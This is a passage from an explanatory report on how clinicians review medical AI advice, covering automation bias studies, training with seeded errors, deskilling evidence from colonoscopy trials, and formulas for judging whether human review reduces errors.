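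The result also doesn't show that the training protects physicians against bad advice. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. A physician who copied its answers without reading the cases would have scored about 83%, well above the trained physicians' average. Because copying would have scored so well, the test can't separate careful users from careless ones.

A course could raise physicians' average scores while making them worse at catching AI errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and that physicians accept 60% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. After a course on prompting, they trust it more and accept 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They now accept 81 correct answers instead of 54, so their average score probably rises. But they also accept eight of the ten wrong answers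 instead of five, so the share of errors they catch falls from 50% to 20%.

### Studies of medical students

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 students who had finished their basic coursework but not begun their main clinical rotations. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct AI-generated explanations, and one saw misleading explanations that often drew a wrong conclusion from true premises.

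The results below come from a news report, Solan's *Study* (2026). The middle column is calculated from the report's figures on the kinds of error students made.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Chose the wrong answer that the misleading explanation promoted | Average confidence (3-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | about 20% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | about 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | about 64% | 1.92 |

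Misleading explanations roughly tripled the share of students who chose the wrong answer those explanations supported, while correct explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Both kinds raised students' confidence by about the same amount. Students who saw misleading explanations were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could no longer rely on feeling unsure to spot their mistakes.

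These students had very little knowledge to check the explanations against. If the questions had five options, as is common in such exams, the 21% in the group without explanations is about what guessing would produce. Correct explanations helped surprisingly little, given that students who follow bad explanations should also follow good ones. The correct explanations may have pointed less directly to a particular option. The trial is good evidence that students can't check an explanation of something they don't yet understand, but weaker evidence that sound AI explanations are useless to them.

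*AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, seems more encouraging. It followed 372 Chinese medical students through 12 months of supervised hospital rotations, in which they used AI to read images and suggest diagnoses. Students who used the AI more actively at the start tended to report better critical thinking a year later. A student one standard deviation above average in AI use scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher in critical thinking, after adjustment for earlier scores and other differences.

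Students rated themselves by questionnaire on all three measures (AI use, AI literacy and critical thinking). The AI use questions covered how far they critically evaluated the AI's recommendations, and the critical thinking questions covered whether they systematically evaluated the evidence. Students who see themselves as careful would score highly on both. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't establish cause. It also didn't test whether students noticed wrong advice.

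An editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggests that the two studies may not conflict. The Chinese students worked through real cases with guidance from experienced clinicians, while those in the Teng trial read finished explanations alone. This difference could well matter, but every student in the longer study was supervised, so that study can't show what supervision contributed. The studies also measured such different things that there may be no conflict to explain, since students can come to feel more critical over a year and still accept a convincing wrong answer.

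In the third study, a pilot, students did receive some training. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94.

Students whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias. The study had no group that skipped the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture prevented some harmful changes. The lecture didn't prevent all of them, and Hayden and colleagues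 recommend adding a teacher-led debriefing.

### Practice cases with seeded errors

To practise catching errors, trainees need cases in which the teacher knows where the errors are. A session could run like this:

1. The teacher chooses cases that trainees at that level can usually solve alone.
2. The teacher saves an AI output for each case and plants an error in some of them, such as an overlooked allergy.
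3. Trainees record their own answer, then read the output and accept, change or reject it.
4. After each case, the teacher immediately gives the right answer and shows how trainees could have found the error.
5. At the end, the teacher counts the errors each trainee missed and the correct outputs each one spoiled.

Teachers already use parts of this method. In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine*, new medical students critique ten saved ChatGPT outputs in small groups and get individual feedback on the references they cite. Because the outputs are fixed, teachers can prepare for likely criticisms, whereas letting students write their own prompts would have produced more than 150 different outputs. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI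 advice for practising clinicians too.

The proportion of errors matters. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, asked final-year students at Imperial College London to judge GPT-3.5's answers to ten exam questions, five of which were wrong, and gave them immediate feedback. For the typical question, 61% of students judged the AI's answer correctly, or 56% after the researchers excluded those who gave vague or inaccurate reasons, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

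On individual questions, a median of 71% of students recognised the wrong answers as wrong, but only 57% recognised the correct answers as correct. The correct answers may have belonged to harder questions, and fewer students responded as the session went on. But looking for mistakes may also have made students too suspicious. A practice set in which half of the outputs are wrong could teach people to reject AI advice, which would do harm in a clinic where most of it is right. Including three or four errors in 20 cases, without telling trainees the number, would be a reasonable compromise, though nobody has established the best proportion.

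Waldock and colleagues conclude that people need enough knowledge of a subject to appraise an LLM's answers about it. The students in their study named pathology teaching and case discussions as their best preparation. Only 5% of those who answered a question about "clinical prompt engineering" knew what it was.

### Supervision before and after AI use

Abdulnour and colleagues recommended in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2025 that supervisors ask for a trainee's reasoning both before and after the trainee uses AI. Beforehand, a supervisor might ask what the trainee thinks is wrong with the patient, which findings support that, and what else could explain them. Afterwards, the supervisor might ask what the AI added, what the trainee checked, and why they changed or kept their answer. The later answers can show whether the trainee reviewed the AI's output or accepted it only because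 it sounded confident.

Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* describes a written record in which clinicians note their initial opinion, the AI's prediction and their final decision, with reasons for any change. Clinicians and others interviewed for the guidance warned that the record must be quick to make. The guidance also recommends that training cover the opposite of automation bias, when clinicians dismiss AI advice because it contradicts their intuition. Supervisors should therefore question trainees as closely when they override AI advice as when they accept it.

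Yang and colleagues suggest that supervisors voice their doubts about AI outputs on ward rounds, so that students hear how an experienced doctor checks them. In *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, classroom instructors similarly explained the reasoning behind each correction when students presented AI-generated cases that contained mistakes. The students said they might otherwise have learned the wrong information.

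This training depends on supervisors being able to recognise the errors. Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggested category was wrong, so supervisors should do the seeded cases themselves before teaching with them.

### Briefings on a tool's known failures

General warnings may do very little. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses in three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their answer 15.9% of the time when the screen warned them that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and 15.3% of the time when it didn't. Students rarely followed the advice even without a warning, so there was little room for a warning to reduce how often they did. And because both diagnoses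 fitted each case, the trial couldn't test whether warnings help people catch errors.

Warnings helped in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. The participants, who weren't clinicians, classified images of a made-up disease by whether dark or light cells were more common, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. They followed fewer of its wrong suggestions when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. In another experiment in the paper, warned participants still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI.

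A warning is probably most useful when people have a way to check the advice, as these participants did by looking at the colours. Warnings are also more useful when they are specific. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, one biased model predicted pneumonia too readily in patients aged 80 or older. If a hospital's tool had this bias, a five-minute briefing before a shift would be enough to tell doctors about it, explain how many of the tool's pneumonia predictions in that age group are wrong, and show them one example. The doctors would then know which patients to examine more carefully. The hospital should repeat the briefing when the software changes, and should remind staff that the tool can also fail in ways nobody has found yet.

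### One case from first assessment to debrief

This invented case combines these methods. A 68-year-old woman has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, caused by pneumonia. She has received two litres of fluid, but her blood pressure is still low. In the past hour she has needed more oxygen, and the trainee hears new crackles in both lungs.

1. **First assessment.** Without AI, the trainee writes that the lungs seem to be filling with fluid. The plan is to stop giving extra fluid and start a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The trainee is 70% sure.
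2. **AI advice.** The screen recommends another litre of fluid because the blood pressure is low and a blood test suggests poor circulation. Both facts are true. The seeded error is that the advice ignores the lungs.
3. **Comparison.** The trainee lists the findings that fit the advice and those that contradict it, and asks which of them the AI received. It had the blood pressure and test results, but not the examination.
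4. **Final decision.** The trainee orders half a litre and writes that this is a compromise.
5. **Feedback.** The supervisor explains straight away that more fluid is likely to make her breathing worse and that the first plan was better.
6. **Debrief.** The supervisor asks why the trainee moved towards the AI's answer after noticing that it lacked the examination findings. The trainee says that the advice quoted exact numbers, while the crackles were only an impression.

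The supervisor can use the trainee's answer to decide what to teach next. This trainee knew the medicine but gave a measurement more weight than a bedside finding, so the next step might be to confirm the finding with a lung ultrasound. A trainee who didn't know that fluid can collect in the lungs would need a lesson on sepsis. One who feared blame for overriding the AI's advice would need to hear from the supervisor that it is acceptable to do so for good reasons.

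The supervisor should then present a similar patient whose lungs are clear, whose circulation improves with fluid, and for whom the AI is right to recommend more. Otherwise the trainee may learn only that the AI recommends too much fluid.

### The objection to relying on training

*The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a commentary based on workshops and observation in hospitals, argues that continual "digital literacy" training adds to clinicians' workload and creates a false sense of security. Clinicians aren't software specialists, and some can't rebut an AI's output however many courses they take. Making them the overseers turns a complex problem into a matter of individual responsibility.

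Training takes a lot of time. A 20-hour course for 200 physicians takes 4,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one physician. It could also create false security. Clinicians may leave a workshop more confident without having shown that they catch more errors, and managers may treat a list of completed courses as proof that review works. The argument that clinicians need software expertise to question AI advice is less persuasive, because a doctor can see that a dose is dangerous without knowing how the model produced it.

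Redesigned workflows still need people with good judgement. Someone has to decide when a clinician and an AI disagree, and a system that defers difficult cases to clinicians sends them the ones that need the most skill. Clinical training seems to help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations had much less influence on people with clinical training, though they still had some.

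In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), when the AI was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time and trainees were never right. The percentages imply four of six clinicians and none of four trainees, so the result is only suggestive. None of the participants had formal education in AI.

This supports the reply, but it is mainly an argument for clinical knowledge, including the practice without AI that maintains it. It is a weaker argument for long courses about AI. A hospital could reasonably keep the AI teaching short, specific to the tools its staff use, and within the time they already have for learning. The Mayo workshop, for instance, replaced one session of a journal club.

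### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have compared how trained and untrained clinicians respond to wrong AI advice. The Qazi trial of traffic-light warnings enrolled only physicians with AI training, so it had no untrained group for comparison.

A useful trial would randomise physicians to a course on judging AI advice or an equally long course on an unrelated clinical topic, so that both groups had the same time away from work and the same attention from teachers. A few weeks later, all the physicians would judge the same 20 short cases with AI advice, which would contain deliberate errors in four cases. They would not know how many errors to expect, and the markers would not know who had taken which course. A third group could take a course only on operating the tool, to show whether the content of the training matters. The researchers should test everyone again after six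 months, since any increase in vigilance may fade.

About 70 physicians in each group would probably be enough to detect an increase in the catch rate from 40% to 55%. This assumes the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a moderate correlation among each physician's four results.

The trial must also report the wrong-override rate. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, catching 15 percentage points more of its errors prevents 1.5 mistakes per 100 cases. The course adds the same number of mistakes if trained physicians wrongly override an extra 1.7% of the correct outputs. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, an extra 0.3% is enough to cancel the benefit, and a trial of this size couldn't detect such a small change. Training people to question AI is therefore most likely to do more good than harm with tools that are often wrong, or where a missed error does far more harm than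 an unnecessary override.

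## Keeping clinicians able to work without AI

A course can teach clinicians when to doubt AI advice, but to correct it they need to be able to do the task themselves. They keep that ability through practice, and automation takes some of that practice away, as Bainbridge pointed out about industrial operators.

Experienced clinicians who rely on AI for a skill may lose it (deskilling), and trainees who do so may never acquire it (never-skilling). BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares never-skilling to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. If AI produces the first list of possible diagnoses for every patient, trainees don't practise making one, and will probably struggle to notice when the AI's list leaves something out. Developments Today's *Why the warning is gaining urgency* reports that a Perspective in Nature Medicine also warns of "mis-skilling", in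 which students absorb the AI's mistakes.

Experienced clinicians may recover a lost skill with practice, but trainees who never learned it would have to start from scratch. Their weakness may also stay hidden while the AI works. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, from the limbic, reports an editorial's warning that colonoscopy AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until it is taken away.

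### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in November and December 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months or so before the AI arrived with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first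 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
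| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, showed no fall, but the doctors found too few of them to rule out a fall.

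The later group of patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, but was slightly younger than the earlier group (median age 59 versus 62). The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so some difference between the groups may remain after adjustment.

The centres' work also changed when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have hurried, though their total workload may not have risen much, since the screening examinations had stopped. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Patients from the waiting lists may also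 have had fewer adenomas.

Chance may also have contributed to the fall. A centre with an unusually high rate in one quarter tends to have a lower rate in the next, and the centre with the highest starting rate had the largest fall, from 39.7% to 27.6%. Rates fell at all four centres, but without that centre the overall fall is 4.5 percentage points and no longer statistically significant.

The figure that fits the deskilling explanation least well is the 25.3% detection rate with AI in the same months. AI usually raises detection, yet this rate was also below the 28.4% that the doctors achieved before they had AI. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. A comparison with similar centres that had no AI during those months could have shown which, but the study didn't include one.

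Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and looked less carefully on days without them. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that reliance on AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them look for polyps. A habit of waiting for marks would probably be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill.

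### Replies and later studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to others, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible in general, but the Polish doctors found no more adenomas with AI than they used to find without it, so the figures show no sign that they put the freed attention to good use.

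In a reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials. They also agree with other correspondents that the loss could be greater for sessile serrated lesions, growths that take more effort to spot and that the researchers did not count in their detection rate.

The later study most similar to the Polish one found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

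| Colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval rules out a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but not a fall of up to about five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

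Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. And AI didn't help the trial's experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it.

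A third study is closer to the Polish situation, because its doctors worked both with and without AI over the same three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. It is, but the study wasn't randomised. Doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, so some deskilling could have slowed their progress unnoticed.

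Sánchez considers the Polish result an early signal, and later studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is less likely. To test whether AI causes such a loss, researchers could randomise centres to receive AI now or a year later, and measure unaided detection at all of them throughout. A fall in detection only at the centres with AI would be strong evidence that AI caused it.

### Trainees who learn with AI

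The evidence on never-skilling in colonoscopy is more limited and mostly favourable to AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised procedures. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and sessile lesions in 12.5%, compared with 30.3% and 7.1% for the others.

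This study is less precise than its 6,000 patients make it look, because each group had only three doctors and one unusually careful doctor could produce much of the difference. The doctors were also not randomised to their training. The study does show that people can learn to find polyps well while using AI. They may even have learned from the AI, since a box around a polyp they had overlooked is immediate feedback. The AI-trained doctors also tended to examine the bowel for longer, although data on this were missing for 38% of patients.

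This result may not carry over to chatbots. A trainee using polyp-detection AI still has to steer the camera and watch the screen, and can see whether a marked spot looks like a polyp, whereas one who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis can skip all the reasoning needed to reach it. Never-skilling is therefore a more serious risk for diagnostic reasoning than for spotting polyps, though this is an inference from how people practise, and no long-term study has tested it.

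### What a unit gains and loses overall

Even if the Polish fall was real and AI caused it, a unit could still be better off with AI, because doctors find more adenomas while it is on. The trial by Repici and colleagues randomised 685 patients to colonoscopy with or without AI. Sánchez reports that AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The trial's own estimate was that the rate with AI was 1.30 times the rate without it. Most of the extra adenomas were smaller than 10 mm.

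If a unit uses AI in a share *p* of its colonoscopies and finds adenomas in a share *A* of those, its overall detection rate is

*pA* + (1 − *p*) × 22.4%

The result depends on *A*, and there are at least three reasonable values for it.

| Assumption about detection with AI | Rate with AI | Overall rate if 90% of colonoscopies use AI | Use of AI needed to match the old 28.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
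| AI multiplies the doctors' old unaided rate by 1.3 | 36.9% | 35.5% | 41% |
| AI multiplies their new, lower unaided rate by 1.3 | 29.1% | 28.4% | 89% |
| The Polish centres' actual rate with AI | 25.3% | 25.0% | Not possible |

A unit that uses AI 90% of the time could therefore find adenomas in either 7 more or 3 fewer patients out of 100 than before it had AI. If doctors have only become worse at noticing polyps on the screen, AI can make up for the loss by marking the polyps, but it can't if doctors have become less thorough at exposing the bowel lining, because it only analyses what the camera shows.

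Under all three assumptions, patients examined without AI are worse off after its introduction than before. If the system fails for a week in which the unit does 100 colonoscopies, doctors will miss an adenoma in about six patients that the same doctors would have found before AI was introduced.

Budzyń and colleagues point out that in randomised trials the same doctors often treat patients with and without AI, so deskilling could lower detection in the comparison group and make AI look better than it is. If deskilling had lowered the comparison group's 40.4% detection rate in the Repici trial by the same proportion as the Polish rate fell, the doctors' normal rate would have been about 51%, and AI would have added fewer than 4 points instead of 14. Nobody knows whether this happened, but a hospital that recorded its detection rate before it bought the AI can compare that rate with its rate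 using AI.

### Ways to protect skills

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" practice, in which doctors do some of their routine work or simulations without the system. No published trial appears to have tested whether this preserves skill. The Polish study is discouraging, because the AI was off for 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) in the second period. If AI caused the fall, doing nearly half of the procedures without AI didn't prevent it.

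Those AI-off days may have failed to help because a doctor who misses a polyp usually doesn't find out. Practice with feedback seems more promising. Endoscopists could search recorded examinations for polyps that experts have already identified, then immediately see which ones they missed. Practising on recordings also avoids withholding AI from patients. At the detection rates in the Repici trial, if AI were turned off for 100 colonoscopies, doctors would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients. For scans and written cases, clinicians can practise on real patients by giving their own answer before seeing the AI's.

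Another proposal is to delay trainees' access to AI until they can do the task alone. The drawback is that AI may help inexperienced doctors most. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised their detection of larger polyps by about 8 points but did not improve experienced doctors' detection. Given this result and those of Orzeszko and colleagues, the case for keeping polyp-detection AI from supervised trainees is weak. The case is stronger for chatbots that suggest diagnoses, because the Teng trial found that students without enough knowledge can't tell good explanations from misleading ones. A compromise is to let trainees use the chatbot only after writing down their own diagnosis and reasons.

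Periodic tests without AI can show that a clinician is losing a skill, though they can't preserve it by themselves. Sánchez proposes audits of unassisted competence as a safety measure, but notes that they still need validation. An individual endoscopist's detection rate in ordinary work is too imprecise to show such a loss reliably. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by that doctor before AI was introduced, and as many again afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 in each period. A set of recorded cases with known answers would give more information in less time, because it can include far more polyps than a normal day's work.

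Ophthalmology Times describes an article that recommends putting independent reasoning first in early training, measuring clinicians' performance without AI, and setting a minimum amount of unaided practice, just as pilots have to keep up their manual flying skills. The comparison with pilots supports requiring unaided practice, and the Polish researchers cite a study in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual skills. But a hospital can't work out its own minimum from aviation. Ten unaided scans a month might be plenty for one task and far too few for another, and nobody has measured how quickly clinicians lose each skill. Until someone does, a hospital could set a provisional minimum and raise it if test scores fall.

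### What professional societies and hospitals do now

Professional societies have begun to put these concerns into their guidance. In 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues). The curriculum's key recommendations include basic competence in standard endoscopy, avoiding over-reliance on AI, and continuous monitoring of performance. They don't include a minimum number of procedures to perform without AI.

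*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends training that maintains hands-on clinical judgement. It also recommends periodic "AI-off" practice, but doesn't specify how often.

The British Society of Echocardiography, whose members examine the heart with ultrasound, relies mainly on education to address the risk of deskilling. Its position statement, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), proposes basic training in data literacy, interpreting AI models and quality assurance. Patients and members of the public whom the society consulted wanted staff to stay competent for times when AI is wrong or unavailable. The training could help staff question the software, but it is not enough to keep them competent because it gives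 them no practice at measuring a heart without AI.

Hospital leaders are also discussing the problem but have set few concrete rules so far. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" and asked which skills doctors need to retain. The clearest examples of hospitals turning AI off come from research. The four Polish centres did so on set days, and Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen was one of the Norwegian clinics that removed it for the last phase of the trial. Both arrangements were meant to measure AI's effects, so they don't show that hospitals routinely turn AI off to protect clinicians' skills.

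### Which skills are worth keeping

Clinicians have let skills lapse before. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and senior executive at the MetroHealth System, used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not be able to handle complications because "they don't know how to open the abdomen". Tanner reports that, 15 to 20 years later, Chehade thinks better technology lets surgeons handle many of those complications without open surgery. If hospitals had insisted that every surgeon stay practised in open surgery, trainees would have had less time to learn the operations that most of their patients now need.

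This is a good argument against trying to preserve every skill, but hospitals still need some surgeons who can do open surgery, because it can't yet be avoided in every case. The comparison with AI review is also imperfect. A keyhole surgeon is still operating and can see that the operation is going badly without being good at open surgery, whereas a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis has to know how to diagnose to see that it is wrong. Chehade's example therefore fits AI that runs safely without review better than AI that depends on a reviewer.

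For each skill that AI might replace, a hospital can ask:

- If the AI stops working, does someone have to do the task before it comes back?
- If the AI gives a wrong answer, does the hospital rely on a clinician to notice?
- Does anyone need the skill to supervise the AI in other ways, such as auditing its results or teaching trainees to check it?

If the answer to all of these questions is no, the hospital can probably let clinicians lose the skill. Otherwise, the answers suggest who needs to keep it. To cover outages, the hospital needs enough skilled people on each shift. To catch the AI's mistakes, every reviewer needs the skill. For audits, a few specialists may be enough.

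| Skill | Needed in an outage? | Needed to catch AI errors? | Needed for other supervision? | Who should keep it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting polyps during a colonoscopy | Yes, if the examination has started | Yes, the AI may leave a polyp unmarked | Yes | Every endoscopist |
| Making a first diagnosis in an emergency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every emergency doctor |
| Measuring the heart by hand on ultrasound | Sometimes | Partly, staff must recognise a wrong measurement | Yes | Some staff on each shift, but all must be able to recognise errors |
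| Reading retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease | Usually not, the photographs can wait | No, if the AI runs without review | Yes, for audits | A small group of specialists |
| Working out a standard risk score by hand | No, a simple calculator will do | No, other software can check the sum | No | Nobody |

The heart measurement shows that a hospital may need to keep only part of a skill. Someone who can see that the software has traced the wrong edge of a heart chamber doesn't need to be able to trace the right one quickly. But people may learn to recognise a bad tracing by making many of their own, so trainees may need to practise tracing by hand more than their later work will require.

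If a hospital relies on clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes, they need their skills for every patient the AI assesses, even if it is out of service for only 1% of the year. The hospital can relax this requirement if it later decides that the AI is safe enough to run without review. It should do so gradually, because it can cancel practice sessions in a day but would need years to train a new specialist.

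## Measuring whether the review works in daily use

A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes should find out how many they catch and how many new ones they make. If the AI's error rate is *e*, the catch rate is *c* and the wrong-override rate is *w*, the share of cases still wrong after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI produces 1,000 outputs and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the errors, leaving 30, but also change 3% of the 950 correct outputs to something wrong, adding 28.5 errors. After review, 58.5 outputs are wrong, 8.5 more than without review.

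These reviewers aren't unusually bad. The pathologists in the lung study did worse on both measures.

### When review reduces errors

Review helps only if reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil, so *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. Dividing both sides by *ew* gives

*c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so review reduces errors only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a correct one. In the example they are only about 13 times as likely (40% divided by 3%).

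| Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | AI errors left | New errors | Total wrong per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 3% | 30 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 60% | 3% | 20 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 40% | 1% | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| 60% | 1% | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 |

Raising the catch rate from 40% to 60% prevents 10 mistakes and barely makes the review worthwhile, while cutting wrong overrides from 3% to 1% prevents 19. With an AI this accurate, hospitals may gain more by stopping reviewers from changing correct answers than by helping them catch more errors, which hospitals tend to see as the purpose of review.

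The required ratio rises as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, the ratio only has to exceed 4, and the same reviewers would reduce 200 errors to 144. If it is wrong in 1%, the ratio has to exceed 99, so reviewers who catch 40% of errors must spoil fewer than about 0.4% of correct outputs. A review step that reduced errors with an old version of a tool can therefore do harm with a more accurate one, even if the reviewers haven't changed.

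The formula counts all mistakes equally. If a missed AI error does twice as much harm on average as a wrong override, the required ratio falls from 19 to 9.5, and the reviewers in the example do more good than harm. A hospital should therefore decide how bad each kind of mistake is before it collects data, and count the most dangerous errors separately.

### Estimating the catch rate with seeded errors

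A hospital can estimate the catch rate using seeded errors, which teachers also use to give trainees practice. The most realistic ones are mistakes the AI made in past cases where the right answer is now known. The hospital mixes these with correct outputs and presents them to its regular reviewers in the usual software and at the usual pace.

If reviewers catch 24 of 60 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 52%. Halving the width of that interval would take about 240 seeded errors. The true uncertainty is larger if a few people judged most of the cases, because 60 answers from six reviewers carry less information than 60 from 60 reviewers. It is also larger if many of the errors were alike.

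The test is small but still informative. With a wrong-override rate of 3%, reviewers would need to catch 57% of errors to break even, which is above the top of the interval for their catch rate.

The wrong-override rate is harder to estimate precisely. If reviewers wrongly override 9 of 300 correct outputs, the estimate is 3%, but the confidence interval is about 1.6% to 5.6%. With a catch rate of 40%, that range means 45 to 83 wrong outputs per 1,000 after review, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the review helps. A seeded test therefore needs many more correct outputs than errors.

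### Checking real work with a second reading

The results of seeded tests depend on which errors the hospital chose to insert. To check whether those results hold in ordinary work, the hospital can have a second clinician judge a sample of real cases from the original evidence. The second clinician should not see the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision, because the AI could then mislead both clinicians.

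The second clinician should read outputs that reviewers changed as well as ones they accepted. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an AI and human staff extracted hospital quality measures from records. When the two disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time. A hospital that counted every change as a caught error would have reported almost twice as many caught errors as there really were.

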